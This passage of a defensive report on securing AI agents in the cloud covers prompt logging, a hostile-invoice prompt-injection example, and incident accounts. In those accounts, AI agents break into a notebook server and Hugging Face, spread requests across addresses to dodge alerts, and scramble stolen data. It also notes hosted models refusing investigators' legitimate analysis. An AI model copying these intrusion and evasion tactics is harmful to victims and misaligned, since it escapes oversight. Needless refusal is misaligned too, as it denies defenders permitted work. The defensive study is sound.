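Even a complete chain proves only that the hidden line was in the model's input before the model named the tool. The investigator could test whether the line caused the query by running the logged prompt twenty times with the line and twenty times without. If the query for every supplier's payments appears only when the line is there, the line is very probably the cause. This test works only while the provider still offers the same model.

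*17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (knightmare, 2026), an engineer's post in Chinese, recommends putting the same task ID in the records of models, tools, processes, networks and identities. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such records, already supports this, so companies don't need to wait for a product made for agents.

On Bedrock, the application can put the conversation's ID in a metadata field of each request. The caller fills in only that field of the prompt log, so a compromised application could put a false ID there. AWS fills in the role and session name itself. If the application fetches separate temporary credentials for each conversation and uses the ID as the session name, the ID also appears in CloudTrail. An intruder who controls the application could still request new credentials under a false session name. A token that identifies both Marta and the assistant also helps, but only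 at services that log both names.

### The cost of keeping prompts

Storage costs the wholesaler almost nothing. If each of its 200 daily questions takes five model calls, and each call adds 20 KB to the log, the company stores about 7 GB a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, it would pay roughly 15 cents a month by the end of the first year. A service with a million calls a day would store about 7.3 terabytes in the same period and pay around $150 a month, plus the cost of collecting and searching the logs. The vendor guide Binadox's *Mastering AWS Bedrock Security* warns about both the volume of these logs and the sensitive information in them, but the sensitive information is a much bigger problem for the wholesaler.

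If Daniel asks about the pay-review memo, its text goes into the prompt log without the memo's access restrictions. An administrator who can read the log can then read the memo's text, which Marta can't. The log also contains whatever staff type, such as a question about a colleague's sick leave. Prowler recommends limiting access to the logs, encrypting them and setting a date to delete them.

The wholesaler could delete full prompts after 30 days but keep the IDs, file versions and hashes for a year. An investigator could still identify which documents the model had received and open their old versions in the bucket, but couldn't recover what the user typed. Thirty days of prompts also wouldn't have covered an attack as slow as the one that began at Context.ai. It would make sense to keep prompts longer for an assistant that reads payments than for one that books holidays.

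### What companies say they can reconstruct

The November 2026 Palo Alto Networks survey, which also produced the 38% figure for incidents tied to agents' excess permissions, suggests that many companies can't complete such a chain. Forty percent of organizations said they couldn't reconstruct what an AI agent did, and the share was 46% in financial services (Riley, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*). The 2,800 respondents were cloud security executives and practitioners in 13 industries (Lagonsin, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks flags AI agents cloud security risks*).

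In *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, Pogorelec (2026) words the result differently, writing that organizations "have been unable to" reconstruct an agent's actions. A company that failed once and succeeded fifty times would fit this description but not Riley's. Such wording can greatly change a result. In the same survey, for example, 75% of organizations could trace code from a developer's change to the running system, but only 33% could do so for most of their production workloads.

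One cause may be how logs attribute agents' activity. Riley reports that 53% of the survey's respondents said their logs record it under a developer's identity or personal access token. An investigator then has to separate the developer's actions from the agent's before tracing what the agent did.

Almost all respondents (97%) were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their company's AI, but only 36% could monitor its behavior in production. So at least 61% were confident without being able to monitor it.

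Palo Alto Networks sells products to "govern agents", so it benefits from a finding that companies can't. The answers may still be honest, and they could understate the problem, because the survey didn't test anyone's ability to reconstruct an agent's actions and some of the other 60% may never have tried.

### From a notebook to a database in 69 minutes

On 10 May 2026, Sysdig observed an intrusion that it believes an AI agent carried out after the initial break-in. The intruder got in through a known flaw in marimo, a notebook program in which people write and run code in a browser. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, gives the times in UTC:

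| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | The intruder connects to the notebook server |
| 18:24:14 | The intruder starts collecting credentials from the server |
| 19:26:31 | The intruder uses a stolen AWS key for the first time |
| 19:26:52 | The intruder requests a login key from AWS's store for secrets |
| 19:30:30 | The intruder uses the login key to enter a gateway machine |
| 19:32:23 | The last gateway session ends, with the internal database copied |

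Clark says the whole attack took less than an hour, but these times span 69 minutes. The shorter figure would fit if the count began when the notebook session ended, at about 18:38.

The length of each stage matters more to a defender than the total. Defenders alerted when the intruder began collecting credentials would have had an hour to revoke the AWS key before its first use. If the alert had come only at that first use, they would have had less than six minutes to save the database. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, only 19% of organizations said they detected cloud threats within four hours, and revoking or replacing compromised developer credentials took 2.5 days on average.

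The intruder also avoided a common kind of alert, which counts requests per network address. Within 22 seconds it made 12 requests for secrets through 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that runs servers around the world, so each address sent only one or two. Counting requests per key would have revealed all 12.

Clark's evidence for an AI agent is fairly strong. The commands included a stray planning note in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do". They also limited the length of each result and put separators between results, which would help a model read them. Clark's claim that the agent guessed the names of database tables is weaker, because the agent had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before copying one.

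An agent can write new commands for each target, so a rule that matches a known sequence may miss the next attack. Clark therefore recommends detecting what an intruder is trying to do, such as reading credentials or copying a database. Sysdig sells software for this, but the advice also fits what happened at Hugging Face two months later.

### The weekend at Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were inside its infrastructure for "roughly two and a half days", according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. They gained administrator access to several clusters at 22:43 UTC on Saturday, 11 July. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, more than 39 hours later.

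Hugging Face credited AI with detecting the intrusion. It uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security alerts, and links between several alerts exposed the attack. Hugging Face was more critical of its defenses in its later timeline. According to noze's summary, several tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts weren't given a high enough priority or combined into a full account of the attack in time. According to knightmare, the tools had linked some of the signals, but those signals didn't reach the on-call engineer.

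These accounts are compatible because AI-assisted triage found the attack, but the warning didn't reach the right person soon enough. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Without that change, a more accurate detector might have made little difference over a weekend.

AI was more clearly useful in the investigation that followed. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Most victims won't have such a complete record, so they are unlikely to get the same result.

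Some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable because the models had split, scrambled and compressed their data. According to noze, once investigators reproduced the encoding key, they recovered four times as many of the secrets the models had collected as a plain search had found.

Hugging Face had first sent the attack data to hosted models, which refused to analyze it. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. Providers could also approve security teams in advance, though this would give criminals a reason to steal an approved account.

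OpenAI had evidence from the attacking side, but it also took time to connect that evidence to Hugging Face's investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in production would have flagged the models' activity as unsafe. It is now expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which may reveal an agent's aim before an audit log shows any harm.

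### Which signals help?

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, compared public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion with its own detection rules. It recommends watching for four outcomes, even when an approved agent causes them:

| Outcome | At Hugging Face | Harmless agent activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| A worker starts a command line or download tool | A template ran commands on a dataset worker | A coding agent runs a test |
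| A program collects credentials | The models read secrets from the worker's environment | A deployment agent reads its settings |
| Someone uses a credential in an unusual way | The models used a node's identity to get other accounts' tokens | An agent uses a new tool for the first time |
| A program contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data | The models sent packed data through public websites | A research agent sends a compressed file to a new site |

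Monitoring on the machine can detect the new command line, but defenders need Kubernetes and cloud audit logs to see what someone does with a stolen credential. Some Kubernetes events deserve an alert almost regardless of who causes them. For example, few programs have a good reason to create a pod with access to the node's file system, as the models did.

Elastic also lists signs that an intruder is an AI agent, such as repeating an action that has already worked or following a skilled command with a malformed one. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists repeated actions too, along with parallel execution. A company's legitimate agents may also repeat actions and work in parallel, so Elastic advises using these signs only to add context to stronger alerts.

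Elastic matched its rules to the attack after reading how it happened, and demonstrated its tool for linking alerts on mock data. It acknowledges that the rules don't cover every variation. The exercise shows which parts of the attack the rules address, but not how soon the rules would have detected the models or how many false alarms they would have raised.

False alarms are a serious problem because normal agents vary so much. Suppose the wholesaler's ten agents each handle 200 tasks a day, and each of the four outcomes sets off a false alarm in 1% of tasks. Staff would receive about 80 false alarms a day. If an alert required two particular outcomes in the same task, and the outcomes were independent, staff would receive about one every five days. But the outcomes often won't be independent, since an agent with a new job may use a new tool and contact a new site in the same task. Requiring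 two outcomes also gives an intruder more time before the first alert.

The hostile invoice is even harder to detect, because the assistant queries the usual database from the usual machine during office hours, using its usual role. The wholesaler can get a better signal by comparing each query with the question that led to it. If Marta asks about Holm Timber and the assistant looks up every supplier, the application can raise an alert at once, as long as the session ID links the two records. This check would still miss an invoice that makes the assistant give Marta a false answer without running an unusual query.

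## Who is responsible for which control?

The wholesaler's application can raise an alert when the assistant looks up more suppliers than Marta asked about, but someone has to write that check. Neither AWS nor the company that made the model can do it, because they don't know which lookups the accounts department needs. The cloud industry's standard division of security duties predates AI agents and leaves some of their risks unassigned.

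### The ordinary division

Under shared responsibility, the provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, and the customer protects what it puts on top. The boundary depends on the type of service. If the wholesaler rents a bare virtual machine, it has to patch the operating system. If it rents a managed database, the provider does the patching, but the wholesaler still decides who can log in. With a finished application such as Salesforce, it controls little besides its users, its data and the settings. A publicly accessible storage bucket is therefore normally the customer's mistake, even though the provider's software serves the files.

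AI adds a model's behavior and an agent's tools to the things that the parties have to divide. For the Amazon and Google services described so far, the duties fall roughly like this:

| Control | Model the customer runs | Hosted model called by API | Managed agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Customer creates the roles, and the provider's IAM enforces them | Customer decides which roles and keys can call the model | Provider may create the agent's first identity, and the customer has to check or replace it |
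| Data | Customer protects training files, weights and prompts | Customer chooses what to send, and the provider protects it while processing it | Customer chooses the data sources and who can read the agent's memory, which the provider stores |
| Model behavior | Customer tests and updates the model, even if someone else trained it | Model's maker trains it, and the customer writes prompts and sets guardrails | Model's maker trains it, and the customer writes the agent's instructions |
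| Tools | Customer writes and runs them | Customer's application usually runs them | Customer chooses them, and the platform may run them |
| Logs | Customer records prompts and answers | Provider logs the calls, and the customer turns on prompt logging | Provider supplies logging tools, and the customer has to link the records |

The wholesaler has the most control, and the most work, when it runs its own expense model. With a hosted model, it can't inspect the weights or the training data, so it depends on the maker's tests. The maker may also replace the model, leaving the wholesaler with test results for a model it no longer uses. A managed platform takes over more of the work, but it can leave the customer responsible for permissions someone else wrote.

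### Duties that fall between the parties

AWS and Google created broad default roles for agents and then advised customers to replace them. Every version of the shared responsibility model assigns access control to customers, so customers are formally responsible for these roles. A fairer rule would hold whoever writes a policy responsible for its first version and the customer responsible for any later changes.

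Responsibility is harder to assign for harmful actions that nobody forbade. When the hostile invoice makes the assistant collect every supplier's payment records, the records leak even though everyone did what they promised: AWS and the database enforced the permissions they were given, and the model's maker had published test results in which some injections succeed.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) divide an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control covers only the data. They propose "action control" for the other three, with a check when the agent acts. The wholesaler has to write those rules because nobody else knows its business. It could make one person responsible for each tool. For example, Daniel could decide who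 may receive payment confirmations, and a developer could turn that decision into a rule.

Responsibility is also unclear when an incident involves several companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face separately investigated a break-in for days before either realized they were working on the same one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users as future work. Until those are defined, customers have to assign responsibilities in contracts, which can state how soon a supplier must report a breach and which logs it must keep.

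### What the frameworks add to cloud controls

A control is a safeguard that somebody can check, such as a second factor on staff accounts. A framework is an organized list of controls or goals.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has the most complete list of controls for AI. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 controls in 18 domains. They include everything in the CSA's older matrix for cloud services, so a company that uses the older one can extend its existing work. The domain that the cloud matrix lacks, model security, has 13 controls. One of them, MDS-13, covers secure model serialization, which means saving a model to a file safely. A company that applied it properly would presumably refuse pickle files from untrusted sources.

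No law requires anyone to use the matrix, but a customer can write it into a contract. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the assessment and audit materials in the new version matter more than the extra controls. A supplier can assess itself with a questionnaire or hire an outside auditor, then publish the result in the CSA's registry. The package also includes separate guidance for cloud providers, model providers, application providers, customers and "orchestrated service providers". One company can have several of these roles. The wholesaler is a customer of the hosted model and the application provider for its invoice assistant, and it may count as a model provider if it trains the expense model itself.

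NIST has two projects under way, and both have changed their names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It ranks goals but doesn't prescribe specific safeguards. Its clearest addition to ordinary cloud guidance is a focus area on withstanding attacks carried out with AI. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and shows no later draft.

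The other project adapts SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use. An overlay adjusts such a catalogue for one type of system. In January, NIST (2026) outlined the first AI overlay, for models that predict things such as when a machine will fail or which job applicant will do well. Its entry on least privilege suggests "unique, non-shared identities" for training pipelines, the services that run models and the agents that monitor them. It also suggests limiting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computers. General cloud guidance doesn't single out these components. Following the suggestion would give the wholesaler's pipeline its three separate roles.

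Another entry in the outline, which recommends checking incoming data for system commands much as programmers look for SQL injection, is less convincing for language models. Such a check would have helped at Hugging Face, where a field for a number contained a template that ran code, but it would do little against an invoice containing a plain-English request for a list of payments.

The overlays are optional even where the catalogue is mandatory, and NIST says organizations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. The overlays are also late. NIST planned to publish the first two volumes for comment by the end of June 2026, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October, still listed only a concept paper and the January outline. The volume on agents is the last of five, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if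 it has the resources.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued *AI Data Security* (2025), which covers the data that companies use to train and run AI models. The cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued it jointly with NSA, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) lists digital signatures on trusted revisions and records of where data came from among the main recommendations. Cloud guidance often covers who can change a file, but seldom calls for a history of every file used to build a model. The agencies can't enforce the advice, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that federal agencies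 and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review it.

### The legal duty in Europe

Article 15 of the EU AI Act binds companies only for AI systems classed as high-risk under the Act, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use, must keep it appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout its life. The system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but an injection is an attempt to change a system's outputs.

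The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this duty from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to those in products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company should therefore take its date from the Act's current consolidated text rather than a guide from 2024 or 2025.

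The wholesaler's invoice assistant almost certainly isn't high-risk. A tool that ranked the wholesaler's job applicants would be, and the wholesaler would have duties even if it had bought the tool. It would have to follow the provider's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, so 30 days might be too soon to delete prompts. If it substantially modified the tool or sold it under its own name, it could also take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15.

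The CSA compared the 247 controls in its matrix with the Act and found that 50 have a full counterpart in the Act, 112 have a partial one and 85 have none. The comparison does not measure how much of the Act the matrix covers, so a company could implement all 247 controls and still break the law.

### A design for agents on Kubernetes

Frameworks mostly leave the technical settings to the reader. Podala Narasimha supplies many of them in a design for agents that manage programs on Kubernetes, published in October 2026. It starts from the assumption that an attacker who gets an injection past the model controls every tool call the agent makes. Each layer therefore has to work without the model's cooperation:

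| Layer | What the design specifies |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Each agent has its own service account and short-lived cloud credentials, and carries the user's identity when it acts for someone |
| 2. Authorization | Agents get mostly read-only roles, and Kubernetes rejects their requests to delete a program or stop all its copies |
| 3. Isolation | Code that an agent writes runs in a temporary sandbox with a separate kernel and no credentials |
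| 4. Network | An agent can contact only a gateway, the model and the service that looks up addresses |
| 5. Tools | The gateway checks the arguments of every call and blocks a tool whose description has changed since approval |
| 6. Data and secrets | Passwords stay with the tools, and the agent's memory records where each entry came from |
| 7. Detection | Software stops any sandbox process that looks for credentials, and staff rehearse shutting an agent down |

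Rules for human approval and spending limits apply across all seven. An approval covers one exact call and expires, so an agent can't get permission for a harmless change and use it for a different one.

In this design, who is responsible for the same layer also depends on the cloud provider. Google offers a managed sandbox for agents, and Microsoft offers one that runs each pod in a small virtual machine. Amazon had no managed version when Podala Narasimha wrote, so its customers had to install and patch the isolation software themselves. Google's and Microsoft's services have built-in rules that limit connections by site name, though Microsoft charges extra for them. Amazon's customers need additional software or a proxy to do this.

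Nobody has reported testing the whole design. Podala Narasimha evaluated it by matching ten kinds of threat to its layers and working through four hypothetical attacks. The paper gives no attack success rates, delays or costs, and reports no red-team exercise.

A test might well have caught a mistake in the sample rules. In one imagined attack, a log entry leads the agent to try to shut down a shop's checkout, and if the gateway fails to stop the call, a Kubernetes rule is supposed to reject it. But the printed rule applies only to accounts in the agents' namespace (a subdivision of a Kubernetes cluster). The request comes from a tool's account in a different namespace, so the rule would not apply. The paper does say elsewhere that the rules should cover tools as well, and the fix would take about a line. If three independent checks each missed 5% of harmful calls, about one harmful call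 in 8,000 would get past all of them, compared with one in 400 if a mistake like this disabled one check.

The rules also allow some unwise actions. The sample rule forbids reducing a program to zero copies, but an agent could reduce it from fifty copies to one, which might be nearly as bad on a busy day. In production, the gateway would first send the change to an engineer for approval. Podala Narasimha lists "harmful but policy-compliant actions" among the remaining risks and accepts that approvals cause delay and fatigue.

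### Do frameworks reduce incidents?

A skeptic could say that organizations are producing frameworks faster than anyone can show that the frameworks work. Within a year, NIST released its draft profile, the overlay outline, the incident report and a draft classification of attacks on AI agents, which is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The overlay outline refers to the 2025 edition of that classification, so NIST may have to update the overlays before it has finished them. The CSA published the new matrix and announced a further annex. None of these is a study of whether companies that adopt the controls have fewer incidents.

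The CSA plans pilot assessments of its annex for the first half of 2027 and benchmarking for the second half, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). This work may provide some evidence, but pilots mostly show whether assessors can apply a framework rather than whether it prevents attacks.

Good evidence that a framework reduces incidents would be hard to collect. If 10% of companies had a relevant incident each year and a framework halved that, a one-year study would need about 435 companies with the framework and 435 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies that volunteer for a framework are probably more careful to begin with, so even a clear difference might not be due to the framework.

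A framework can still be useful without evidence behind it. With a shared list, customers don't each have to write their own questions for suppliers, and a company may notice a risk it hadn't considered. The frameworks also overlap less than their number suggests. Bregkou compares the CSA's matrix with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and finds that AIUC-1 lacks 104 of the matrix's controls. By design, 97 of those, such as physical security, are left to older standards.

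For a small company, the time matters more. The CSA's questionnaire has 320 questions, which would take 80 hours at 15 minutes each. The wholesaler would do better to spend the first of those hours narrowing its roles and then testing individual controls, which takes much less work than testing a framework. It could put twenty hostile invoices into a copy of its system, switch off one control at a time and count the harmful calls that get through. Podala Narasimha proposes a similar test for the Kubernetes design.

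### Extending established practice

Most of the useful additions extend what cloud administrators already do. For example, engineers review each other's changes to cloud infrastructure. In *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, would let an AI agent propose such changes but not apply them without the same review.

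Thakker also explains that a hijacked agent can misuse a password it never sees. Companies often keep passwords in a proxy, which adds them to requests as a model gateway does with keys, so an agent has no password to leak. But if the proxy adds credentials to any request the agent sends, the hijacked agent can still do everything the password allows, and the proxy becomes another confused deputy.

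| Established practice | What it misses for AI workloads | Proposed extension |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A permitted action may have nothing to do with the user's request | Fix the permissions for each task before the model reads outside text |
| Short-lived credentials | A hijacked agent uses valid credentials | Check the arguments of every call, and tie credentials to one machine |
| Password proxy | The proxy may serve any request from the agent | Give each agent its own identity and limits at the proxy |
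| Review of code changes | Prompts and tool descriptions can change what an agent does | Fix their versions, and block a tool whose description changes |
| File permissions and backups | A poisoned file can affect a model long after its deletion | Sign trusted versions, and record which files trained each model |
| Containers | Agents write and run code that nobody has reviewed | Run that code under a separate kernel, without credentials |
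| Approved network destinations | Data can leave in prompts to an approved model | Remove secrets and personal data before they reach the prompt |
| Audit logs | They omit the text that led to an action | Link prompts, file versions and tool calls with one session ID |
| Revoking access after a breach | False records may remain in an agent's memory or index | Keep earlier versions of both, and restore them |

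Several of these extensions rely on a gateway or proxy, which attackers may target as they did LiteLLM. Thakker warns that putting a secret in a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret, so the company should run the gateway on a separate machine and restrict who can change its rules. In the table of duties, that work belongs to the customer in all three arrangements unless a provider agrees in writing to do it.
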